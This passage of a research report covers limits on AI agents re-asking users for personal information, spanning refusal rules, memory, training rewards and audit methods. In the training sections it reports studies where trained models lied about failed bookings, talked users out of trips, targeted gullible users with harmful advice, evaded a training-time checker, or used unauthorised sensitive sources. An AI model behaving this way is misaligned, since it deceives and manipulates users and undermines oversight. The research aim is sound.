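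Diamantis writes about courts, but developers have even more freedom to choose a convenient comparison when deciding what their own agents may do. Contextual integrity is therefore more useful for deciding which facts an agent may request than how often it may ask for the same one. A simpler rule about what an agent may do after a refusal leaves less room for dispute.

### Pressing when someone may be in danger

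In *Repetitive Persistence*, Darata (2021) explains a technique emergency dispatchers learn for persisting with callers who are too upset to cooperate. The dispatcher repeats a request together with a reason the caller will care about, such as "Bob, I need you to listen very carefully so we can help your son," using exactly the same words, volume and tone each time. Rewording the request can make the dispatcher sound unsure, which may frighten the caller further.

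Most of this persistence doesn't follow a refusal. A screaming caller hasn't decided to withhold an address, and would almost certainly want the dispatcher to get it. But sometimes the person is withholding something. A patient with chest pain might be too embarrassed to tell a triage agent whether they have taken a drug for erectile dysfunction, and such drugs can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure when combined with nitrates, a common heart medicine. The patient could die if the agent accepts "I'd rather not say" without following up.

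Even here, good practice does not make help conditional on an answer. Darata warns dispatchers against implying that they will send no help until the caller answers their questions. In *Responding To Reluctant Callers*, Anselmo (2026) draws on 16 years of emergency work and finds that saying "I need you to answer these questions so I can send help" can make the dispatcher an obstacle. She suggests first telling callers that officers are on their way, then explaining that the questions will help the officers when they arrive. Both articles offer professional advice rather than experimental results, but a triage agent could easily follow the same order.

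Repeating a request may also be the wrong way to persist. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then declined up to ten suggestions to seek outside help. The average number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked what was stopping them.

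The simulated user was refusing help rather than information, and the study measured what chatbots said, not whether it helped anyone. Nepal and colleagues conclude that dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but that repetition alone is not enough. Rather than repeat a question word for word, an agent might do better to ask the patient with chest pain what worries them about it, or to let them tell the clinician privately.

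Operators may apply a safety exception too broadly. An insurer, for example, could claim that knowing about a user's drinking protects the user's health. The exception should therefore apply only when serious harm is likely soon and the answer would change what someone does to prevent it. Choosing an insurance plan meets neither condition.

### A graded rule

No single position handles every case well, but the positions can be combined. The candidate rule below depends on why the agent has no answer, and the last column gives the basis for each part.

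| Situation | What the agent may do | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| The user misunderstood the question | Explain it and ask again | Practical: an answer to a different question is no use |
| The user doesn't know | Use one neutral probe or offer help working it out, then accept a blank | Survey evidence, though not on income |
| The user hesitates or asks why | Answer honestly and leave the choice open | Values, with weak evidence that reasons help |
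| The user refuses | Mention once any consequence they may not know about, without asking again, and carry on | Mostly values |
| The user reopens the subject, or a new need arises | State the need and ask once | Values |
| Serious harm is likely soon | Repeat the request with a true reason, while help goes ahead | Values and professional practice |

In every situation, the agent may not invent reasons, use guilt or withhold help that doesn't depend on the answer.

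Allowing one probe after "don't know" is a compromise. Kuha and colleagues warn that probing can replace an "error of omission" with an "error of commission". Their advice against probing may not apply to income, though, because people can look it up.

The evidence for stopping after a refusal is only indirect. Surveys gain little from trying to persuade people who have refused, and people gave false details to some data-seeking chatbots. If a direct experiment found that asking once more, politely, produced mostly true answers and almost no regret, the case for allowing it based on benefits and harms would be much stronger. Someone who thinks a refusal should be final might still object.

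The ban on guilt and invented reasons is also based mainly on values, since users may not complain about friendly manipulation. Manipulation is wrong because it gets an answer by interfering with the user's decision, even if the user doesn't notice.

Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, gives a reason for the rule on withheld help. He argues that consent is by default invalid if someone gave it because another person had attached a penalty to refusing. An adviser that won't show any plans without an income figure has attached such a penalty, unlike one that merely can't calculate a subsidy without it.

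A new need must come from what the user is trying to do. If a user declines to state their income and later asks, "How much help would I get?", the adviser can reply that it needs an income estimate to answer. An operator's wish for a complete customer record does not count as a new need, nor does the fact that ten minutes have passed.

### Refusals without a "no"

Clausen's argument about indirect refusals applies outside sexual situations because it draws on research into everyday conversation. People often turn down an invitation by saying "next time" and expect to be understood. A user who answers a question about income with "Can we just look at the plans?" is refusing in the same way.

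When an agent can't tell whether a user is hesitating or refusing, it should assume a refusal. If the user was only hesitating, they lose little, because the agent has mentioned the subsidy and they can come back to it. The opposite mistake is worse, because the agent pushes someone who has already said no. If the user gives a vague reply such as "Enough to get by", the agent could say, "I can help you estimate it, or we can leave it out", which suits both a user who doesn't know and one who would rather not answer.

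"Maybe later" is harder to interpret. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes an assistant called Leon in which a model decides which replies count as refusals and turns those into lasting rules. The study notes that the model could mistake "maybe later" for a refusal or fail to recognize it as one. The safest reading is that the user will raise the subject if they want to. An operator that offered no other way to decline certainly shouldn't treat the phrase as an invitation to ask again. In 2018, according to Deceptive Design, Instagram repeatedly asked users over several months to turn on notifications, and the only way to decline was "Not Now".

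### Children and required answers

A child's refusal should count for at least as much as an adult's, but a child's agreement should count for less. Nissenbaum notes that the norms of a setting may require consent from a parent as well as, or instead of, the person concerned. If a homework assistant asks a ten-year-old what her parents earn, her willingness to answer doesn't make the question acceptable, especially since the information is about them. If the service needs the figure, it can ask the parents instead of pressing the child.

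A child may also say "I don't know" to avoid a question that embarrasses them. An agent talking to a child should therefore drop a sensitive question after either reply. If the child seems to be in danger, the safety exception applies, but only to information needed to protect them, such as whether they are safe now.

The law requires an answer to some questions on forms. Nissenbaum gives the example that American taxpayers must report their earnings to the tax authority. An agent helping with a tax return can't present the income field as optional, and explaining that the return will be incomplete without it is not a threat. The agent should explain this once, continue with the other questions, and mention the gap again when the user tries to submit, because that is when the missing answer matters.

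But the answer must actually be required, and a company can mark any field on its own form as compulsory. The agent should be able to explain who requires the answer and what the user can still do without answering.

### Inferring and remembering instead of asking

An agent that isn't allowed to repeat a question might find the answer another way. It could estimate a user's income from their job, postcode and rent, or look it up in earlier conversations. Nissenbaum argues that the norms protecting a fact still apply when someone infers it. If the norm is that Facebook learns someone's sexual orientation only when they post it, working it out from their network of friends is a violation. Likewise, if a user refuses to state their income, the agent shouldn't estimate it.

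Many assistants already store personal facts without being told to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026, ACM Web Conference) examined the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, 65 of whom had stored memories. For 96% of the 2,050 memories, the researchers found no sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to remember anything. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some requests.

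About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% described something psychological, such as a goal or a fear. About a third of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive details unless users asked. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the memories, and it agreed with human checkers about personal data only 74% of the time.

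Most memories closely followed what people had said, but some were guesses. When a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That guess is harmless, but a similar one could turn a question about food banks into a note that the user is poor. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), OpenAI introduced a more advanced version of the memory system in January 2026, after the researchers had collected their data.

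An assistant with memory can also draw out new information without asking directly. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) had a language model play 300 users, with details taken from US census data, over 80 sessions each. Assistants with access to their memory often included earlier details and guesses in their replies, and users confirmed them or let them pass. By the later sessions, the records revealed more about these users than about those whose assistants lacked that access.

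Declining to discuss a subject didn't protect the simulated users. Those with low incomes declined to talk about income more often than others did, and after a refusal the model's next guess shifted towards a low income. This made its guesses more accurate for low-income users and less accurate for everyone else. The researchers had told these users not to state any personal details, so real refusals may follow a different pattern. Still, an agent that obeys a ban on repeating questions could draw conclusions from the refusal itself.

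Kaneko and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy, which was to instruct assistants not to state, assume or ask users to confirm personal details unless the user raised them. This reduced the personal information revealed in the records to about the level found without memory, and the replies remained just as helpful. They tested two models with simulated users, so the test needs repeating with people.

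That instruction governs what an agent says, but a persistence limit must also govern what it does about a fact the user declines to share. The agent shouldn't record a guess about that fact or use a guess to choose a plan. If the user stated their income in March but declines to in November, the agent shouldn't quietly use the old figure. It could say, "I have an income figure from an earlier chat. I won't use it unless you tell me to, and you can delete it." Models may not follow such restrictions reliably. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites a test by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which leading models had violation rates of up to 69% for remembered details that didn't suit the task.

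The agent does need to remember the refusal itself, or it will ask again in the next conversation. *A Life of Its Own* found that some companions store refusals as part of how they represent the relationship, and it found no code that shows this record to the user. A better record would contain only the item and an instruction, such as "Don't ask about 2027 income", with no guess about the reason. The user should be able to see and change it. When enrolment opens for 2028, the adviser may need a different year's income and can ask for it once.

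## How could training cause or prevent excessive asking?

A developer who adopts a limit like the graded rule above still has to get a model to follow it. Training can teach the model to stop after a refusal, but it can also teach the model to ask more than the developer intended, especially if part of the reward is for learning about the user.

### Rewarding a model for knowing the user

Wan and colleagues designed such a reward because ordinary training produces models that suit the average user. A teaching model that gives every student hands-on activities may score well overall while failing students who prefer stories. If a conversation is scored only at the end, the score also gives little indication of which early question helped.

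In their formulation, each user has a type *u*, which stays the same throughout the conversation and which the agent can't observe. The agent holds a belief *b*, meaning a probability for each possible type, and revises it after every reply using Bayes' rule:

*b_next(u) ∝ P(reply | conversation so far, u) × b_now(u)*

The sign ∝ means that the agent scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to prefer stories or hands-on activities, and asks how they like to learn. If 80% of students who prefer stories would answer "I like stories", but only 20% of those who prefer hands-on activities would, that answer raises the probability that the student prefers stories from 0.5 to 0.8. In the experiments, a second language model estimated these probabilities by reading the conversation.

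At each turn, the agent receives

*r = R + γφ(b_next) − φ(b_now)*

Here R is the original reward, and φ measures how good the belief is, for instance by the probability it assigns to the user's true type. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

According to a theorem by Eck and colleagues that the paper relies on, adding this difference doesn't change the best policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to say next. Whatever φ adds at one turn, it subtracts at the next. Over a long conversation, only the starting belief still affects the total extra reward, and the agent can't change that belief. The extra reward may still help the model find the best policy sooner.

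If R measures the quality of the final recommendation but not the burden that questions place on users, the best policy under R won't account for that burden either. By the theorem, the new reward can't correct this.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than it sounds. The theorem assumes a conversation that could go on forever, with γ below 1. If a conversation ends and γ is 1, the extra terms add up to φ at the end minus φ at the start, so the agent is rewarded for learning more about the user. Designers can avoid this by setting φ to zero at the end, but the reward formulas Wan and colleagues list don't include that step. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, which training rarely reaches, and the extra reward is meant to change what the model learns.

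### What each reward taught

Suppose γ is 1 and the agent's accuracy, the probability it gives to the true type, rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after one question and stays at 0.8 after the next. The difference reward is 0.3 for the first question and zero for the second. A reward for accuracy itself gives 0.8 each time, even though the agent learned nothing from the second question. The version that Wan and colleagues tested subtracts the accuracy of a random guess, so it would give 0.3 per turn for as long as the conversation lasts. Models trained on it prolonged conversations, while models trained on a difference reward learned that doing so earned no reward.

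The table shows how often each trained model beat a baseline without the extra reward. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared pairs of conversations and chose the one that suited the student better. In a separate test, it chose the better conversation overall.

| Extra reward | Suited story students better | Suited hands-on students better | Better conversation overall |
|---|---|---|---|
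| Rise in accuracy | 94% | 56.5% | 40.3% |
| Rise in the logarithm of accuracy | 94.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy at every turn | 66.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Size of the change in belief | 66.5% | 81.5% | 33% |
| Certainty at every turn | 0.5% | 96% | 64.8% |

The last row is the most worrying because the agent is rewarded for being certain about the user's type, whether or not it is right. The model learned to steer everyone towards hands-on activities, which made all students look alike to the program estimating their type. In one example, a student says they love stories and games, and the teacher replies, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too." An insurance adviser trained this way could lead users to confirm an income that they don't have. Its conversations might still seem good, because the model trained with this reward also had the highest score for overall quality.

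The students in these experiments were language models, which had no reason to hide how they liked to learn. Wan and colleagues also built the fitness adviser task but tested it only with a scripted agent, which recommended the right exercise plan 88% of the time. One of its questions is "Are you comfortable with your finances?" If the model that interprets the reply returns neither "true" nor "false", the script picks one at random, so a user who declined to discuss money could get a discounted gym membership by chance. Wan and colleagues leave privacy to future research.

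### Training on users' reactions

Developers can also train models on users' reactions to replies. This might seem to protect users, since people who feel pressured can withhold approval.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's replies would receive a heart emoji, and then trained the chatbot partly on those predictions. In a live test with real users, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its tone became more bubbly and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much of this training also produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without making the replies more helpful.

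Hearts would be a poor safeguard against pushing, because only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, so most people's discomfort would go unrecorded. People also liked the reciprocal chatbots that Zhan and colleagues built to collect their personal information, so rewarding a chatbot for being liked could strengthen that kind of friendly pressure.

In simulations, training on user approval has taught models much worse habits than excessive asking. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had language models play users who rated an assistant's replies. One assistant, whose ticket-booking tool didn't work, learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

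In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave harmful advice almost only to them. A model rewarded for completed forms might similarly learn which reluctant users tend to give in, and press only those. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen, since its conversations lasted one or two exchanges and the researchers designed the gullible users to be exploitable.

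### One point for every field

A simpler reward can cause pushing without any manipulation if it counts only filled "slots", which are like the fields of a form. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards models for learning when and what to ask to fill slots. It reports more successful tasks and shorter conversations, so such rewards don't have to produce nagging.

Suppose the insurance adviser earns one point per completed field, and a user declines to state their income. If a second request has a 50% chance of success, it is worth 0.5 points on average, while moving on is worth nothing, so the adviser asks again. If the user refuses again and the chance is still 50%, a third request is worth as much as the second. The adviser stops asking only when the user answers, leaves or becomes certain to refuse.

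The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty *c* from the agent's reward each time it re-asks. If a re-ask succeeds with probability *p*, it is then worth *p − c* on average, so the penalty stops the agent from re-asking only if *c* is larger than *p*.

| Chance that the re-ask works | No penalty | Penalty of 0.4 | Penalty of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
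| 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A penalty of 0.6 is enough at 50% but not at 70%, so the same penalty may stop working if a developer switches to a more persuasive model. The training itself could have this effect, because it also rewards the agent for getting answers to its first requests, which may teach it to make more persuasive second requests.

If learning the user's income earns the agent only one point, a penalty above 1 would stop it from asking, even if it were certain to get an answer. But if knowing the income also lets the agent complete a subsidy estimate and a sale, the answer could be worth three points or more, and the penalty would have to increase accordingly.

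The penalty also applies only if a person or a detector notices the re-ask. If a detector catches only 40% of reworded requests, a penalty of 1 lowers the agent's score by 0.4 on average, and a re-ask with a 50% chance of success becomes worthwhile again. Raising the penalty to 2.5 would bring the average back to 1. But if the detector also mistakes 5% of ordinary questions for re-asks, each ordinary question would then lower the score by 0.125 on average, and the agent would learn to leave out useful questions worth less than that.

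*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to questions that resolve ambiguity. The reward is the accuracy of the final answer, minus a penalty for each clarifying question and each word of the answer.

They also gave the model the penalty for asking as an input, so that one model could ask freely in some conversations and sparingly in others. Models trained with many different penalties adjusted how much they asked, even for values that were not in their training, while models that only received the penalty in a prompt did not adjust, even when they reasoned step by step. For the insurance adviser, software could sharply raise the penalty for asking about income once a user refuses, but the operator could also lower it to zero.

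### Constraints instead of prices

A penalty puts a price on pushing, and a model can learn to pay it. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, describe this problem in training agents not to reveal private facts to the wrong people. If a score simply adds helpfulness and subtracts leaks, a model can gain by leaking a little in exchange for being much more helpful. Their alternative is

*reward = k₂ + (1 − k₂)H^β if nothing leaks*

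*reward = −min(L^α + H^β + k₁, 1) if anything leaks*

H is helpfulness and L is the share of the sensitive facts that leaked, both between 0 and 1. k₁ and k₂ are constants, and β is above 1. The exponent α is below 1, so even a small leak lowers the score sharply. Once anything leaks, extra helpfulness lowers the score instead of raising it.

Suppose the insurance adviser has completed three fields when the user declines the fourth. With a penalty of 0.4 for asking again, moving on scores 3 points and asking again scores 3.1 on average. If completed fields counted only in conversations without a forbidden re-ask, asking again would forfeit all three points whether or not the user answered, so a model could not raise its score by being better at persuading users who had declined.

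This comes close to a hard constraint, but it has weaknesses. The lowest possible score is −1, so further violations in a conversation that has reached it add no penalty. A single false alarm also gives a good conversation a bad score, which could train the agent not to ask at all. The rule applies only to scores during training. Cheng and colleagues reduced leaks by up to 12.32%, but didn't eliminate them.

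*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with a similar flaw. The reward subtracts 0.1 for each question that a simulated user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that takes a lot of work to answer, and adds 0.05 if every question is easy. But the training formula raises any total below zero to zero, so a conversation that fails at its task scores the same with one bad question as with five. If an insurance company used this reward and counted a missing income as failure, its agent could keep asking after a refusal without lowering its score.

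The experiment still suggests that considerate behaviour needs its own reward. Some simulated users wanted no questions, and others differed in how they wanted the agent to ask. After training on task success alone, the model's score for respecting these preferences fell from 69.1 to 57.4 in a coding task and from 64.8 to 48.2 in a research task. When the model was trained with all the rewards instead, the score rose to 89.3 and 76.9, and task success was about the same as with the task reward alone.

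*PrivMeSA* (2026) similarly found that protecting privacy had little effect on accuracy in a medical system where a local model can consult a remote one. When the reward counted only accuracy, the local model sent out a personal detail in 40.1% of training episodes. Adding privacy terms to the reward lowered that to 6.6%, and accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 49.9% without them. A privacy rule may reduce accuracy more when the agent needs the detail.

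In constrained optimisation, developers set a maximum rate of violations instead of choosing the penalty themselves. The training program raises the penalty while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is well within it, so the penalty keeps up if the model grows more persuasive during training. But the limit usually applies to an average. A maximum of 0.05 re-asks per refusal would let the agent ask 2.5% of reluctant users twice more and leave the others alone. Given the results of Williams and colleagues, we should expect it to choose the 2.5% most likely to give in. The limit therefore needs to apply to each conversation, or at least to the users who receive the most re-asks.

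### Rules, graded examples and preferences

Developers could also write the limit in words and show the model how it applies. A written rule can cover distinctions that a number can't, such as whether a new need has arisen since the refusal, but it is hard to get a model to apply the rule sensibly. Research quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) found that prompting models to protect privacy made them share everything or nothing. A prompt to "respect refusals" could similarly make an agent drop a question that the user had merely misunderstood. The pre-test with GPT-5 also suggested that a new model may interpret old instructions differently.

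Graded examples can make the rule more precise. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected 3,516 judgements, with explanations, from 599 people about what agents had shared in 1,350 situations. Its reward model used these judgements to score new replies, and small models trained this way followed people's privacy norms more closely. *Context Reasoner* (2025) instead trained models to comply with privacy law. Laws offer clearer standards, but few limit repeated questions, so people's judgements would probably be more useful here.

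Reinforcement learning can reduce privacy leaks without making a model less helpful. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for completing tasks using only the information that suited the setting. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports the results for one model, Mistral 7B. Prompting it to reason about privacy cut its leakage rate from 47.9% to 28.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17 on a scale that goes up to 3. After reinforcement learning, it leaked in 31.1% of cases and its helpfulness was 1.84. Llama 3.1 8B, however, leaked as often after training as before, at about 18%. These experiments tested what agents pass on to others rather than what they ask users, so they are evidence about the training methods and not about persistence.

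The most direct training data for handling refusals would be pairs of replies to the same conversation. After a user says "I'd rather not say", the agent might mention the subsidy once and move on in one reply, but sympathise and ask for a ballpark figure in the other. Annotators would mark the first as better, and a method such as direct preference optimisation would make the model more likely to produce replies like it. Annotators would need clear instructions, because they may find the sympathetic reply nicer. *Position* (2026) argues that labels which reward affirmation train models to flatter. Labels that reward warmth could similarly train them to coax users into answering.

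Such pairs would miss an agent that accepts the refusal but returns to the subject six turns later, so some of them should compare whole conversations. Others should show the opposite mistake, in which a user asks "Is that just me, or my daughter's wages as well?" and the agent wrongly treats the question as a refusal.

Training on examples of good behaviour may not be enough either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, first fine-tuned a model on about 1,300 conversations with clarifying questions, but it never asked one in tests. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for when to ask and how useful the question was. The reward for when to ask added 0.3 points if the model asked about an ambiguous request and subtracted 0.3 if it didn't. It also subtracted 0.3 for asking about a clear request but gave nothing for not asking, so the model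 couldn't earn points by never asking questions.

After this training, the model asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Without the reward for when to ask, it asked about 17% and 4%, so the reward encouraged both useful and needless questions. Developers could use the same scheme to reward asking again after a misunderstanding and penalise it after a refusal. If the scheme worked no better than it did here, the agent might still ask again after roughly a quarter of refusals, which is far too often.

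### Simulated users who refuse or lie

Most training for clarifying questions assumes that users cooperate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user always answers accurately. A model trained with such users never encounters a refusal, so a penalty for re-asking would never apply. *PrivMeSA* reports a related problem. Its training method learns from differences between several attempts at the same episode, but the model learned little from one privacy term because nearly all the attempts were equally bad.

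*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) included impatient simulated users. The model asked users questions about a picture they wanted, then wrote a description for an image generator. It earned a reward for each missing detail it recovered. Some users answered every question, while others stopped at an unpredictable point and asked for the result.

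Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage. In tests with impatient users, the model trained with them recovered 65.9% of the missing details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with patient users. Simulated refusals may still be useful, because these impatient users only abandoned the whole conversation and never declined to share a particular fact, so the model couldn't learn to tell the two kinds of refusal apart.

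The researchers then tested the model trained with patient users on 76 people. They answered fewer questions per picture than with the untrained model (2.8 instead of 4.9), finished sooner and got closer matches. But each question was about 21 words longer. Questions also grew by 22 to 37 words in the simulations when the number of questions was fixed. A limit on the number of questions therefore doesn't necessarily limit how much users have to read and answer. The insurance adviser could stay within such a limit and still ask about wages, savings and benefits in one message.

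When the trained models could decide when to stop, they usually stopped too soon and recovered fewer details. A model that asks too little could pass a test for excessive asking and still give poor advice. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) describes the opposite fault in K2-Think V2, which often worked out what users meant but scored badly because it took too many turns. Developers need to score both faults, because correcting only one may cause the other.

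For refusals, a developer could write simulated users who withhold particular facts. Some would never give in, others would answer truthfully if the agent explained itself, and others would invent a figure. Because the program knows the true income, it can reward true answers and penalise false ones. If half of those who refused answer the second request and 40% of their answers are false, a reward of 1 for a true figure and −1 for a false one makes the re-ask worth

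*0.5 × (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1) = 0.1*

rather than 0.5. A much smaller penalty would then be enough. But the developer has to guess how often people lie or give in. If most simulated users give in on the second request, the model will learn that a refusal is the start of a negotiation.

### Rewarding advice without the missing answer

Developers can also reduce what the agent gains from asking again. Suppose it earns 1 point for completing the income field, or 0.8 for giving good advice after a refusal, such as showing plans with and without a subsidy. Asking again with a 50% chance of success then gains it 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 points, on average. This works even if the detector misses reworded requests, because the agent gains little by evading it.

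The method also teaches the agent what to do next, whereas a penalty teaches it only what to avoid. But if advice without an income figure gets the same reward as advice with one, the agent may stop asking about income at all. Giving the 0.8 reward only after a refusal solves that problem, but the agent could then easily encourage people to refuse, for example by asking, "You'd probably rather not tell me what you earn?" The booking assistant that talked users out of their trips shows that this is plausible. The reward should therefore depend on whether the first question was clear and neutral as well as on what followed.

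### A counter outside the model

A limit can also be enforced outside the model, like the cap in NORC's chat software. A program can keep a list of the items a user has declined and block any message that asks for one of them again. The operator can inspect this program.

If the program recognises 90% of refusals and 90% of later requests for the same item, and the errors are independent, it will stop 81% of re-asks. It must also allow a question when the user reopens the subject. *IntentRL* (2026) measures repetition by converting sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meanings and comparing them, and it increases the penalty as a question recurs. This could catch "What's your income?" after "What do you earn?", but it may miss "Would you say you're comfortable financially?" It also can't distinguish a question the user refused from one they misunderstood.

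A language model can make finer distinctions. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker examines who would receive each piece of information and whether that is appropriate, and it can run as a separate check before an agent acts. In one test, it reduced GPT-4o's leakage rate from 33.1% to 8.3%. A similar checker could examine an agent's questions before the agent asks them.

Developers should be careful about using such a checker during training. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to divert users from booking instead, which was harder for the second model to detect. If the insurance adviser is rewarded for every answer that passes a checker, it may likewise learn wordings that the checker misses. A model has less opportunity to learn what a checker misses if the checker isn't used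 in training.

Preventing an agent from asking a question doesn't stop it from finding the answer elsewhere. *GapLeak* (2026) tested six models in three systems for web agents and found that missing information led them to use more sensitive sources without authorisation. Limiting what the agents were allowed to use didn't make those sources inaccessible, and when defences of this kind worked, the agents completed fewer tasks. For example, an insurance adviser with access to a user's email could obey a ban on repeating questions and still open a payslip.

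An agent could also work out the income from what the user has already said. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) describes a training method that might discourage this. It trains agents in pairs of situations that differ only in a private fact, so that an observer can't tell from the agent's behaviour which situation it is in. For the insurance adviser, a developer could simulate two users with the same needs who both decline to state their income, one well paid and one not, and penalise the agent for treating them differently. This wouldn't work if the users' needs depended on their income, as a budget for premiums usually does. For payslips and old chat records, the software can withdraw the agent's access once the user has declined.

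## How could an auditor test whether an agent respects the limit?

A program that blocks repeated questions will miss some of them, so someone still has to check what reaches the user. That auditor could be a regulator, researcher or hired firm that had no part in building the agent, and can run test conversations or examine real ones. Either way, the auditor first has to define the limit in terms of things that two people would count the same way.

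### Turning the limit into counts

Coders, the people who label transcripts, will agree only if the rules settle borderline cases in advance. These definitions settle them for the insurance adviser.

| Measure | What to count | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Re-asks per refusal | Requests for an item after the user first declines it, divided by the number of items declined | A range, a comparison or a guess to confirm counts. "You can add it later" doesn't count the first time |
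| Unneeded requests | Requests for anything not on a list of needed items that the auditor writes beforehand | Income comes off the list once the user stops wanting a subsidy estimate |
| Questions per turn | Items requested in one message | "What do you and your wife earn?" is two items |
| False or missing reasons | Share of requests for sensitive items that come with a false reason or none | Check reasons against a fact sheet. A true reason from earlier in the chat still counts |
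| Help withheld | Share of refusals after which the agent doesn't give help that it could give without the item | The user asks for that help, and the agent has two replies to provide it |
| False answers | Share of answers that contradict the user's known facts | Accept an income within 10% of the true one. An openly fictitious name is a refusal |

Re-asks per refusal is the number of re-asks divided by the number of items the user declined. Dividing by every "no" would hide persistence. An agent that asks for income ten more times after the first refusal, and is refused each time, would score 10/11, or 0.91, while an agent that asks once more and is refused again would score 0.5. Dividing by declined items gives 10 and 1. The auditor should also report how many declined items led to any re-ask, because an average of 0.1 could mean one re-ask for every tenth item or ten for every hundredth.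 A question doesn't count as a re-ask if the user has reopened the subject or asked for something that requires the item.

An auditor could draw up the list of needed items using the standard in Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li's *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025), which is the least revealing disclosure that keeps the answer useful. The auditor could run the same request with and without an item, and leave it off the list if the advice is equally good. Asking a language model which items are needed would be less reliable, because Zhou and colleagues found that models predict this poorly and tend towards oversharing.

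An auditor can't use simulated users to measure how often people give false answers, because simulated users lie exactly as often as their designer makes them. The auditor needs real people whose facts are already known, since asking people whether they lied isn't enough. Zhan and colleagues were able to check 20 participants who said they had given their chatbot real information, and the details from three didn't match their records.

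### How well do two readers agree?

Percentage agreement can look impressive when coders are searching for something rare. Suppose a person and a language model each read 1,000 of an agent's messages and each flag 20 as re-asks, but only 10 of the flagged messages are the same. They agree on 980 messages, or 98%, even though each rejects half of the other's re-asks. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

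*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Two readers who each flagged 2% of messages at random would both flag a given message 0.04% of the time and both pass it 96.04% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 96.08%, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / 0.0392, or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Zhan and colleagues tested how well software detects disclosures by comparing its labels with those of one team member, who labelled the personal details in 60 conversations (1,612 turns). Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.818 for NuExtract, a language model trained to extract information, but only 0.32 for Microsoft's Presidio, an older tool. The researchers ran NuExtract on their university's computers, so they didn't have to send the conversations to another company.

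An auditor can therefore count disclosures automatically, at least well enough to compare agents. Counting re-asks is harder, because an agent can reword a question or return to it many turns later. There was also only one human coder, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed.

Language models have done fairly well at judging what chatbots do. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used one to grade conversations for behaviour that helps or harms users. Most experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. But when it graded 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for only 82.5% of them. An auditor should measure both kinds of agreement for re-asks, on a sample with plenty of them.

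### A test, step by step

The best model for a test of re-asking comes from the study of suicidal users who declined outside help. Nepal and colleagues had their program send each further refusal only if the chatbot had just recommended help again. It then changed the subject to medieval history to see whether the recommendation would return. An auditor could adapt this to the insurance adviser as follows:

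1. Write a fact sheet for each simulated user. One might be 41, live with a partner and a daughter, and expect a household income of $52,000. The sheet also specifies which item the user will withhold. The agent doesn't see it.
2. Script the refusals in many wordings. Some should be plain ("I'd rather not say"), some polite ("Sorry, I'm not really comfortable sharing that") and some indirect ("Can we just look at the plans?"). Include users who don't know or misunderstand, to catch an agent that asks too little.
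3. Send the next refusal only if the agent asks again, up to ten times. Then have the user change the subject and continue for another 20 or 30 turns.
4. Run the same users against several versions of the agent. One has no goal of collecting information. Others have operator instructions ranging from "Ask about income if it's relevant" to "Collect income before recommending a plan". Include a version with orders to press people who refuse, to confirm that the test catches it.
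5. Have a language model grade the transcripts against the written definitions, without telling it which version produced them.
6. Have people check every message the grader flagged and a random sample of those it passed, since otherwise nobody will find the re-asks it missed.

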